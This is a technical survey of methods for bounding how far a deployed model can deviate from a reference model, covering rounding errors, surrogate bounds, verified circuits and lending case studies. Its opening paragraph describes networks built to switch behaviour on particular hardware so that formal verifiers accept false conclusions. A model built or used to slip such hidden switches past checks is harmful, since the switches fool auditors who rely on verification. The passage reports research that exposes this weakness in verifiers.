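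In most networks such errors are probably small. But an attacker can build a sum like these that equals 0 on one computer and 1 on another, and use it as a switch in the network. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in theory and on some computers, but behave differently when they detect a particular precision or order of operations. All the verifiers they tested accepted false conclusions about these networks.

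Making the verifier more precise does not solve this problem. A verifier that calculates without rounding still proves a statement about the mathematical network, but the deployed network rounds. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that none of the available tools for comparing networks, including VeryDiff, handles rounding errors in a principled way, which is why they left out a set of networks with low-precision weights.

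For maximum deviation, the gap affects both models. If $\hat{f}$ and $\hat{f}_0$ are the deployed versions, then

$$|\hat{f}(x) - \hat{f}_0(x)| \;\le\; |\hat{f}(x) - f(x)| + |f(x) - f_0(x)| + |f_0(x) - \hat{f}_0(x)|$$

Current tools bound only the middle term. Suppose a lender has a proof that two networks differ by at most 0.05, and its engineers can show that rounding changes each score by at most 0.001. The deployed scores then differ by at most 0.05 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.052. The engineers need to prove the 0.001 limit for every input and every order of operations the computer might use, because testing a sample could miss a hidden switch. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of decimal or binary places, makes this proof easier because the rounding error at each step has a known limit.

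## Whether interpretable models are easier to check

Two small decision trees can be compared in one table, but comparing two neural networks takes specialised tools and often fails. Wei and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer interpretable models, because people can assess their safety with less effort.

Earlier arguments for interpretable models were qualitative. Varshney and Alemzadeh considered them safe by design because a person can read the model and find parts that reflect quirks of the training data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Rudin, 2019) recommended them as the only acceptable choice when the stakes are high.

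The usual alternative to an interpretable model is to keep a black box and explain it with a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates it. But the surrogate doesn't make the decisions. A lender's black box may give an absurd score to an applicant with an unusual mix of features, even if the surrogate gives that applicant a sensible one.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure interpretability, so Wei and colleagues studied a measurable quantity instead, the amount of work it takes to find the maximum deviation. Their claim is therefore narrower than the older one and leaves out other ways explanations affect risk, some of which they list. For example, a lender may face legal trouble if it can't explain a refusal, and explaining too much may reveal personal data or help applicants game the system.

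### A definition based on pieces

Under Wei and colleagues' working definition, a model is interpretable if an analyst can easily divide its inputs into a few pieces and its output changes at a limited rate within each piece. Their better query bound relies on the same condition. A tree with a separate linear formula in each leaf meets it, even though the tree's output can jump from one leaf to the next.

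Some uninterpretable models also fit this description. A Lipschitz neural network has a built-in limit on its rate of change, so it counts as one piece however many weights it has. Wei and colleagues say that such a network would have the same improved search bound as an interpretable model.

The definition also fits some readable models poorly. Suppose an additive model has 20 features and a function with 32 steps for each. If we count its pieces as we count a tree's leaves, it has one for every combination of steps, or $32^{20}$, which is about $10^{30}$. But a person can read the model from 20 plots, and an analyst can find its exact maximum deviation from a reference tree by searching one feature at a time. Additive models are easy to check because their features contribute separately, regardless of the number of pieces.

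The theory gives the better bound only when both models are interpretable, not when one or both are black boxes. A hospital that buys a black-box model and compares it with a simple points system therefore doesn't get the better bound. The points system is readable, which helps doctors judge the results, but it doesn't speed up the search. Wei and colleagues leave open whether further assumptions about the black box would help.

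This result is about models that the analyst can only query. If the analyst has the weights of a neural network, a decision tree is a convenient reference because it returns a constant in each leaf. An ordinary verifier can then bound the network's highest and lowest scores in each leaf, without comparing two networks. A reference with eight leaves requires 16 bounds. However, the leaves may be much larger than the regions that verifiers usually handle. Wei and colleagues note that most tests of verifiers allowed changes of no more than about 0.1 in normalised features.

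### Models that people can read and models that computers can check

If a lender's tree has 100,000 leaves and the reference tree has eight, their leaves form at most 800,000 pairs, so a computer can find the exact maximum deviation quickly. A person who spent ten seconds on each leaf would need about 278 hours to read the lender's tree.

The tree's structure still helps after the search, because a credit officer can read the path that the maximising input follows without reading the rest of the tree. If the tree is balanced, that path has about 17 tests.

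Reading a model can also reveal faults that a comparison misses. If the assessed model and the reference both rely on the same misleading feature, the deviation may be zero, but someone who reads either model can notice the feature. Searching for the maximum deviation therefore replaces only part of human inspection.

Neural additive models have the opposite problem, because people can read their curves but the exact extremes may be hard to compute. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan et al.) examines how this difficulty affects several kinds of explanation. One kind identifies features whose values guarantee a decision. For example, an applicant's income and debt ratio might guarantee that the model approves a loan, whatever the other features are. To check this for an additive model, the analyst needs the lowest sum that the other features can produce, and so must find the minimum of each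 one's function, as in the search for the maximum deviation.

The table shows how hard it is to check such a guarantee, on the standard assumption that the complexity classes P and NP differ.

| Model | Each feature has a small, fixed set of values | Continuous features |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with splines | Fast | Fast |
| Neural additive model | Fast | No method is fast in every case |
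| Ordinary neural network | No method is fast in every case | No method is fast in every case |

By this measure, an additive structure makes a neural network easier to check only when its features have few possible values. With 20 features of 32 values each, the analyst can run each feature's small network on every value, which takes 640 runs. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest dividing continuous features into bins. The result applies to the model in use only if that model bins its inputs the same way.

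Other questions are hard even for simple additive models. Bassan and colleagues prove that, when some features are fixed, counting how many combinations of the other features would leave a decision unchanged is #P-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Calculating what share of all possible inputs has a deviation above 0.30 would be similarly difficult, even though the largest deviation is easy to find. If each feature has few values, storing the model's numbers with limited precision can make the count manageable.

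### Easy checking and large deviations

A model that is easy to check may still have a large maximum deviation. Suppose that in a linear model, each additional $40,000 of income adds 0.8 to the log-odds of approval. An income of $10 million then adds 200, which outweighs any realistic debt, so the predicted probability of approval is almost exactly 1. If the reference tree gives this applicant 0.20 because of a high debt ratio, the deviation is 0.80, the largest possible for that reference score.

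The linear model's simplicity makes this fault easier to find, but no less likely. The analyst can find this applicant by checking the ends of each feature's range. In Wei and colleagues' examples too, the inputs that maximised the deviation of linear and additive models tended towards extreme values. A random forest is much harder to search, but it averages the values in its leaves, so its score stays within their range however high the income is.

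### Checking a surrogate in place of the model

If a model is too complex to check, an analyst might hope to check its surrogate instead. This works if the surrogate is close to the model for every input. Let $\hat{f}$ be the surrogate, and suppose the deviation function satisfies the *triangle inequality*, which means that going from one output to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Then for every input $x$,

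$$D(f(x), f_0(x)) \le D(f(x), \hat{f}(x)) + D(\hat{f}(x), f_0(x))$$

Neither term on the right can exceed its own maximum over the certification set, so

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x)) \le \max_{x \in C} D(f(x), \hat{f}(x)) + \max_{x \in C} D(\hat{f}(x), f_0(x))$$

If the surrogate is within 0.05 of the model everywhere and within 0.20 of the reference everywhere, the model is within 0.25 of the reference everywhere. If the surrogate also differs from the reference by exactly 0.20 at some input, the model differs from the reference by at least 0.15 there, so the maximum deviation is between 0.15 and 0.25.

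Unlike the absolute difference, the squared difference does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the model returns 1, the surrogate 0.5 and the reference 0. The squared differences between model and surrogate and between surrogate and reference add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, but the squared difference between model and reference is 1. An analyst who used squared differences could therefore report an upper bound that is too low.

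The surrogate's average error can't replace its maximum error. A surrogate with an average error of 0.05 could match the model exactly for 95% of applicants and be wrong by 1.0 for the other 5%. It could also be wrong by any amount for kinds of applicants missing from the sample.

The loan trees from the first example show that an average error can mislead. The old debt tree differs from the new income tree by only about 0.08 on average over the 1,000 past applicants, so someone might use it as a surrogate for the new tree. If the old tree is also the reference, the surrogate's deviation from the reference is zero. Adding the average error to that zero would suggest that the new tree deviates from the reference by at most 0.08, but its maximum deviation is 0.65.

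### Why a guarantee for every input is hard to get

Developers typically train surrogates to make the average error small. In 2022, Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guaranteed a limit on the error over the whole certification set. Finding the largest error is itself a maximum deviation problem, with the surrogate as the reference model, and may be no easier than comparing the assessed model directly with the original reference.

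A surrogate could still save time if the analyst reused it. For example, a lender could prove once that the surrogate stays within 0.05 of a complex model, then compare the surrogate with ten different references. Each comparison would be quick if the surrogate and the references were all small trees.

Wei and colleagues suggest using *quantile regression* to build better surrogates. Ordinary regression aims for a small average error, whereas quantile regression estimates a value that a chosen share of outcomes should stay below. When that share is 99%, training penalizes an estimate that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Versions of the method exist for linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks. Wei and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the method can provide even approximate guarantees.

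High quantiles, like averages, can miss rare cases. The two loan trees differ by at most 0.10 for 98% of past applicants, but their largest difference is 0.65.

Wei and colleagues think a random forest or boosted trees might imitate a neural network very closely on tabular data. An analyst could then compare the tree ensemble with the reference model by searching the ensemble's leaves. A bound on the network's deviation from the reference would still depend on a proof that the ensemble stays close to the network for every input.

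### Circuits with a proved maximum error

Researchers have since proved bounds of this kind for small neural networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for *circuits*, parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a task. They set the outputs of all the other components to fixed values, such as zero. The circuit can then compute outputs from inputs by itself, so it can serve as a surrogate for the full network.

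To check a circuit, Hadad and colleagues give it and the full network the same input and use the verifier α,β-CROWN. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout small regions around chosen images. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and consider one component at a time. They remove the component if the verifier can prove that the tolerance still holds, and keep it otherwise. For comparison, they also run the same search with a test on sampled inputs in place of the proof.

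The table gives averages for the circuits they found. Sizes are in neurons for the digit network and in filters, which detect patterns in an image, for the other networks.

| Images | Size with sampling | Size with proof | Sampled circuits within tolerance throughout the region | Time per circuit with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
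| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than half a second per circuit, but in all four tests most of the resulting circuits failed somewhere in the region. The circuits with proofs stayed within the tolerance throughout it and were only slightly larger. Their extra components matter for inputs the samples missed.

A circuit's accuracy may also depend on the fixed values in the rest of the network. In another test, Hadad and colleagues let these values vary over everything that the full network could produce for inputs in a region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found using zeros or average values stayed within the tolerance, compared with all of those found using the verifier to cover every possible value. This matters to anyone who claims that a circuit explains how the network works, but an analyst who only needs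 a surrogate can choose one set of fixed values and keep it.

Removing one component at a time doesn't always produce the smallest circuit. For inputs between 0 and 1, Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x$$

Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search keeps them all. But the first two cancel, so $x$ alone would be enough. The search can avoid this problem if adding components to an accurate circuit never makes it inaccurate. Hadad and colleagues prove that certain combinations of their guarantees have this property.

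These circuits are still far from what a safety assessment needs. The proofs cover small regions around particular images, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. A circuit is also still a neural network, so a person can't read 19 image filters as easily as a small decision tree, and comparing the circuit with a reference model may require another difficult proof.

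### How simple an accurate surrogate can be

A surrogate that people can read has to be simple, which may limit its accuracy. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, its *Kolmogorov complexity*. If a surrogate is sufficiently simpler than the model by this measure, the two must differ on at least one input. Otherwise the surrogate's short program would also compute the model, making the model just as simple.

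If a model makes yes-or-no decisions, a much simpler surrogate must get at least one of them wrong. But the theorem doesn't rule out a simple surrogate with a small maximum error for a model that returns scores, because the surrogate might be wrong by only 0.000001. For example, rounding a network's weights to fewer digits can shorten its description considerably while barely changing its scores.

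Rao also describes a surrogate whose maximum error is known, for models whose output changes at a limited rate. It uses the same kind of grid as the upper bound from queries, and returns the model's score at the centre of a cell for every input in that cell. Suppose there are $d$ features, each scaled from 0 to 1 and divided into $m$ intervals. If the score changes by at most $L$ times the straight-line distance between two inputs, the surrogate's error is at most

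$$\frac{L\sqrt{d}}{2m}$$

Suppose $L$ is 1 and the surrogate must stay within 0.05 of the model. With two features, 15 intervals per feature are enough, which makes 225 cells. With ten features, the analyst needs 32 intervals per feature and about $10^{15}$ cells, which is far too many for anyone to read.

The grid is sufficient for any model with the given rate of change, but many models have a far simpler surrogate with the same accuracy. A linear model with ten features, for example, has a short and exact description, so it needs no grid. Rao also gives a minimum error for simple surrogates of any model with a limited rate of change, but this result is wrong as stated. A model that always returns the same score is a counterexample, because a very short program can reproduce it exactly.

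### A proposal to borrow methods from physics

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to prove how much a simplified description of a neural network can leave out. Physicists often describe a material by a few large-scale quantities without tracking every particle. They use a family of methods called *renormalisation* to average out fine details step by step and find which quantities still matter at larger scales. For some systems, they can prove that the discarded details have little effect.

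Greenspan and colleagues seek a guarantee of a similar form. An analyst would describe a network by its most important features and choose a quantity to measure, such as the network's score. A proof would then show that changes in the remaining details can't alter this quantity by more than a stated amount. If the description also predicted the score, the analyst could use the description as a surrogate with a known maximum error.

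They think a probabilistic guarantee is a more realistic goal than a strict limit on every discarded detail. It could still allow a large error on a rare input, so it would not give an upper bound on the maximum deviation.

The proposal is a research plan and has not yet produced a guarantee. Greenspan and colleagues intend to begin with artificial data whose structure they know, then build a general tool for real models. They expect to find the right scale for a network largely by experiment. They warn that the tool may require too much computation to run on the most advanced models, and that guarantees from idealised cases may weaken in practice. They also warn that a feature may seem to matter less and less as the description becomes coarser, but still have a decisive effect on the network's large-scale behaviour.

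## What the search found in lending and income data

Wei and colleagues tried their method on three public datasets: US mortgage applications from 2018, the Adult Income data, and 2.26 million loans from the online lender Lending Club. For each dataset, they trained an eight-leaf decision tree as the reference model and compared it with larger decision trees, logistic regressions, additive models and random forests.

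### The data and the reference trees

The mortgage data come from records that the US government publishes. Wei and colleagues kept completed applications for ordinary first mortgages on single-family homes that the buyers planned to live in. They dropped all demographic columns because the law forbids lenders to base decisions on them. They also dropped anything that a lender records only after deciding, such as fees. They then drew a 10% sample and used a fifth of it as the test set.

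Lenders had approved nearly 93% of these applications, so a model that approves everyone would be nearly 93% accurate. The researchers therefore used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the model's accuracy on approved applications and its accuracy on denied ones. A model that approves everyone scores 50% on this measure. The researchers also reported the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen approved application gets a higher score than a randomly chosen denied one. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5.

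| Dataset | Question | Reference tree: accuracy | Reference tree: AUC | Best additive model: accuracy | Best additive model: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Did the lender approve? | 70.9% (balanced) | 0.750 | 72.3% (balanced) | 0.800 |
| Adult Income | Does the person earn more than $50,000? | 85.0% | Not reported | 87.2% | 0.925 |
| Lending Club | Did the borrower repay? | 79.8% | 0.689 | 79.9% | 0.705 |

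The Lending Club tree is no more accurate than a model that predicts repayment for every loan, and the more complex models barely improve on it. Wei and colleagues removed one feature, the total the borrower eventually paid, because a lender can't know it when deciding whether to make the loan. With that feature, models can reach accuracies in the high 90s.

The deviation function was the absolute difference in predicted probability. Searches of larger trees and random forests stopped after two hours. The certification set consisted of balls around the test cases, with radii from zero to unlimited.

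### A dip in the capital-loss function

One comparison on the Adult Income data used an additive model that divides each numerical feature into at most eight intervals. For most radii, the model deviated most from the reference tree in a leaf containing married, well-educated people with high capital gains. The tree gives everyone in that leaf a 0.996 probability of a high income, so finding the largest deviation there meant finding the people whom the additive model scored lowest.

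At radii up to 0.6, the maximising inputs had little or no capital loss. From 0.8 upwards, they all had losses between 1,598 and 1,759 dollars. Wei and colleagues plotted the model's function for capital losses and found that it was oddly low in this interval. People who report capital losses on their tax returns usually have high incomes, so a loss of this size should not count so heavily against a prediction of high income. The researchers suspect an artefact and think it deserves investigation.

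Checking only the test cases would not have revealed the dip, because the real person with the largest deviation in this leaf had no capital loss. Someone who studied all the model's plots might have noticed it, but the search found it automatically. The search does not show why the dip exists, and Wei and colleagues don't report how many people in the training data had losses of this size. If there were many and most had low incomes, the model had learned a real pattern in the data, even if it looks strange.

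### Two disagreements over mortgages

For the mortgage data, the researchers imagined that experts had approved the reference tree and were considering a more accurate additive model. They searched separately for the applications where the additive model's score was furthest above the tree's and those where it was furthest below.

The applications that the additive model scored furthest above the tree all had debt payments of at least 52% of income and included a request for preapproval. The tree gives people with such heavy debts a low probability of approval. The additive model gives a preapproval request a large weight in the applicant's favour. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's assessment and keep rejecting these applicants.

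At a radius of 0, the maximising input is a real application, so a lender could meet this conflict in practice. The applicant's debt ratio was 55%, and the loan would have covered 74% of the property's value. At larger radii, the search found loans that covered less than a third of the property's value. An expert might judge these differently, because the lender could probably recover the money by selling the house. It therefore helps to look at the maximising inputs for several radii.

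For radii up to 0.8, the applications that the assessed model scored furthest below the tree were all in the leaf described earlier, where the tree always returns 0.652. This leaf holds a mixture of applications because several kinds of clearer case go to other leaves.

| Radius | Debt ratio | Loan as share of property value | Property value | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 95% | $415,000 | $77,000 |
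| 0.1 | 45.9% to 46.5% | 100% to 100.9% | $120,000 | Up to $28,500 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 52% | 100% to 100.9% | $120,000 | Up to $28,500 |

Some entries are ranges because the additive model's functions have steps, and all values on a step give the same score. The property value falls sharply between the first two rows because the search moved to the ball of radius 0.1 around a different test application. The applicant's state also changed, which is impossible within a single ball.

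In the last row, an applicant with a low income and heavy debts wants to borrow the full price of a cheap house. An expert who prefers the additive model's lower score for this applicant could improve the reference by splitting the leaf.

### How the maximum changes with radius and complexity

The maximum deviation of the logistic regressions and additive models was larger at every radius above 0 than on the test cases alone. It jumped at a radius of 1, where the search can first change categories. For the additive models on the mortgage data, this jump reached the maximum over the whole input space. Logistic regressions can need a much larger radius, because each numerical feature's contribution keeps growing until the feature reaches the end of its range. On the Lending Club data, the logistic regressions' lowest and highest scores in most leaves were still far from the limits at a radius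 of 2.

The maximum deviation did not change with the radius for single decision trees, probably because the test cases already covered the pair of leaves with the largest difference.

Larger coefficients in a logistic regression led to larger deviations, because the same change in a feature moves the score further. Additive models were much less sensitive to the number of intervals. Finer intervals add detail to a function without necessarily making its highest and lowest values more extreme. On the Lending Club data, the additive models had much smaller maximum deviations than the logistic regressions, probably because their functions level off instead of continuing in a straight line.

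Decision trees with 9 or 10 leaves had a maximum deviation of only 0.114 on the Adult Income data, and it stayed moderate up to 26 leaves. On the mortgage data, it was also small for a tree with 10 leaves but rose quickly as leaves were added. The low starting values partly result from the study's design. The researchers used the scikit-learn library, which builds a tree with a set number of leaves by repeatedly adding the most useful split. If they trained the reference in the same way, a tree with 10 leaves is probably the reference with two extra splits.

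### Deviation, accuracy and robust accuracy

On the Adult Income data, accuracy eventually stalled while maximum deviation, which Wei and colleagues measured at a radius of 0.2, kept rising. For example, one logistic regression had coefficients whose absolute values added up to 12.9, and it was 85.2% accurate. Weakening the penalty on large coefficients raised the total to 79.1, but accuracy was still 85.2%. The decision trees with the most leaves lost accuracy while their deviation remained high, which is a sign of overfitting.

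The researchers also measured *robust accuracy*, which counts a test case as correct only if the model's decision is correct for every input within a given radius of it. They used a radius of 0.1 for both robust accuracy and maximum deviation.

| Model | What happened as complexity increased |
|---|---|
| Decision trees | Deviation rose while robust accuracy held steady, then robust accuracy fell while deviation stayed high |
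| Logistic regressions | Both rose at first, but robust accuracy stalled and then fell once deviation passed 0.94 |
| Additive models | Robust accuracy fell as the intervals became finer |

For the logistic regressions, robust accuracy was still near its peak when the maximum deviation was about 0.94, close to the largest possible value of 1. This can happen because robust accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, is an average over test cases.

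### What the random forest results show

For random forests on the Adult Income data, the upper bound on the maximum deviation fell as the researchers added trees. They suggest that averaging more trees makes the model smoother. On the Lending Club data, the upper bound stayed at about 0.7.

The two-hour search limit probably does not explain why the upper bounds fell as the forests grew. Larger forests are harder to search, and stopping a search early usually leaves the upper bound too high, so the limit should have raised the bounds.

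A falling upper bound does not prove that the maximum fell. Suppose the bound is 0.90 for a forest of five trees and 0.80 for one of 50. The true maxima could be 0.60 and 0.75, and the larger forest would then deviate more. To prove that the maximum fell, the analyst needs a lower bound above 0.80 for the small forest, which means finding an input on which it deviates by more than that. Wei and colleagues found lower bounds harder to get as the forests grew, because the search has to complete a combination of leaves from every tree. But the proof requires a lower bound only for the small forest, so their conclusion that the maximum fell may still be right.

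The published formula for the upper bound can give values that are too low, for the reasons given in the section on tree ensembles. Without the code, readers also can't tell whether this affected the results.

### How strong the evidence is

The mortgage example assumes that experts had approved the reference tree, but no outside expert reviewed it. Wei and colleagues also judged for themselves which maximising inputs were plausible and which model an expert might prefer. Their explanations are reasonable, but the case studies do not test whether a credit officer would reach the same conclusions or make better decisions with this information.

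All three reference trees learned from the same data as the models they were meant to check, so they probably share some of those models' faults. The Lending Club tree is an especially weak reference. It ranks loans better than chance, but a lender would have little reason to treat its probabilities as a standard of safety.

Some maximising inputs are impossible combinations, such as the female husband, and others may reflect errors in the data. For a logistic regression on the Lending Club data, the maximising input among the test cases in one leaf was a loan to someone with an annual income of $1,700 and a debt ratio of 505%. With an unlimited radius, the search reached an income of $100 and a ratio of 999%, which looks more like a placeholder than a real borrower's finances.

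The datasets were all tables with a yes-or-no outcome, and the additive models had no interactions. Wei and colleagues did not retrain the models on different samples, so the patterns might differ with another split of the data. They described the data processing and model settings in detail, but their code was proprietary. Another team would have to write its own search and draw its own 10% sample of mortgages.

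No other research group appears to have published an application of maximum deviation since 2022, but related audits exist. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares a random forest with a logistic regression on clinical data and measures how much they disagree within groups of patients. An analysis of five models confirmed that the choice of comparison model matters. The evidence was much weaker for narrowly defined groups, because few of their members had the medical outcome being studied. A search for the maximum deviation avoids this problem because it needs no recorded outcomes, but it provides no evidence about which model is right.

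### Describing whole regions of disagreement

A maximising input is a single example, so an analyst also needs to know how far the disagreement extends around it and where else the models differ. If both models are decision trees, the overlap between their leaves already provides a region, while for other models several methods use rules to describe the regions.

Some of the IBM researchers behind maximum deviation had worked on this problem earlier. In *What Changed?* (2021), Nair, Mattetti and colleagues approximate each model with a short set of if-then rules, then match similar rules in the two sets. A small change in the training data can produce very different rules even if the model's behaviour is almost the same, so their method penalises dropping rules from the first set when it builds the second.

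The researchers tested the method by picking one rule, changing the recorded answers for cases that only this rule covered, and retraining the model. When they changed most of these answers and kept the penalty small, the method identified the altered rule in almost every run. With a large penalty, the model kept old rules even when the new data no longer supported them.

Nair and colleagues also compared a random forest and an XGBoost model on the Adult Income data. The models had similar accuracies, 80% and 84%, but their rule sets had a similarity of only 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the XGBoost rules had no counterpart in the forest's set. However, the forest's rules reproduced only 81% of its predictions, so some of the difference between the rule sets may come from how imperfectly the rules approximate the forest.

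*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) uses a *joint surrogate tree*, which imitates both models with shared tests near the top and separate branches lower down. A reader can see what the models have in common before seeing where they diverge.

The researchers tested the method on 26 pairs of models from 13 datasets. On average, it needed about 21 rules to describe the disagreements, compared with 337 for two separately trained trees. Its *precision*, the share of predicted disagreements that were real, was similar, but its *recall*, the share of real disagreements it caught, was about 23% lower.

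Two models for home-equity credit disagreed on 17% of cases, and the joint tree's rules caught only 6% of those disagreements, which is far too low a recall for a safety assessment. Adding splits in the regions where the rules predicted disagreement raised precision by 11% on average across the benchmarks, but lowered recall by 15%.

In a case study from advertising, a company's model overestimated how many people who did not own homes would respond to an advertisement, and developers adjusted it to reduce bias. The joint tree showed that the adjusted model predicted responses from even more non-homeowners outside the 25 to 34 age group.

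*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* reports several tests of the rule-finding method DeltaXplainer. In one, the researchers shifted the ages, salaries and education levels in part of a synthetic loan dataset and retrained a random forest. Four rules described where the new forest disagreed with the old one. They covered 640 of 10,000 cases, all with salaries above about 170,000.

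The method worked less well when the differences were subtle or scattered. The table shows average results on electricity-market data, where each rule had to cover at least 1% of the training cases.

| Change to the data before retraining | Number of rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in some features | 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled feature values | 30.3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
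| Slight random noise | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The 1% minimum keeps the list of rules short, but it can leave out small groups, such as the 0.5% of past applicants on whom the two loan trees differ most.

An analyst can use the two approaches together. Haldar and colleagues suggest extending their method to numerical outputs by treating any difference above a threshold as a disagreement. The analyst can then check whether the rules cover the input where the deviation is largest. If they don't, the analyst needs more data from the region around that input or a more detailed tree.

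Several newer tools describe models in other ways. *ReasonX* (2026) can find changes to one person's record that would reverse each model's decision, which would be useful once a search has found a maximising input. However, it explains complex models through a surrogate tree, and in one example the surrogate matched the XGBoost model on only 92.1% of held-out cases. *Delta-Audit* (2025) measures how a model's reliance on each feature changes after an update. *VERBA* (2025) uses language models to describe the differences between two models in words.

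*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes an earlier method that finds regions where two models differ substantially and moves their predictions closer together. This could reduce the maximum deviation, but it could also make the reference model worse in regions where it was the better of the two.

Rules are of little use for images because a condition on a single pixel means nothing to a person. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) instead compares how two models represent images internally and displays the differences visually. The method recovered known differences between models where existing explanation methods failed. It does not measure how far the models' outputs can differ, so an analyst would still need to bound the deviation separately.
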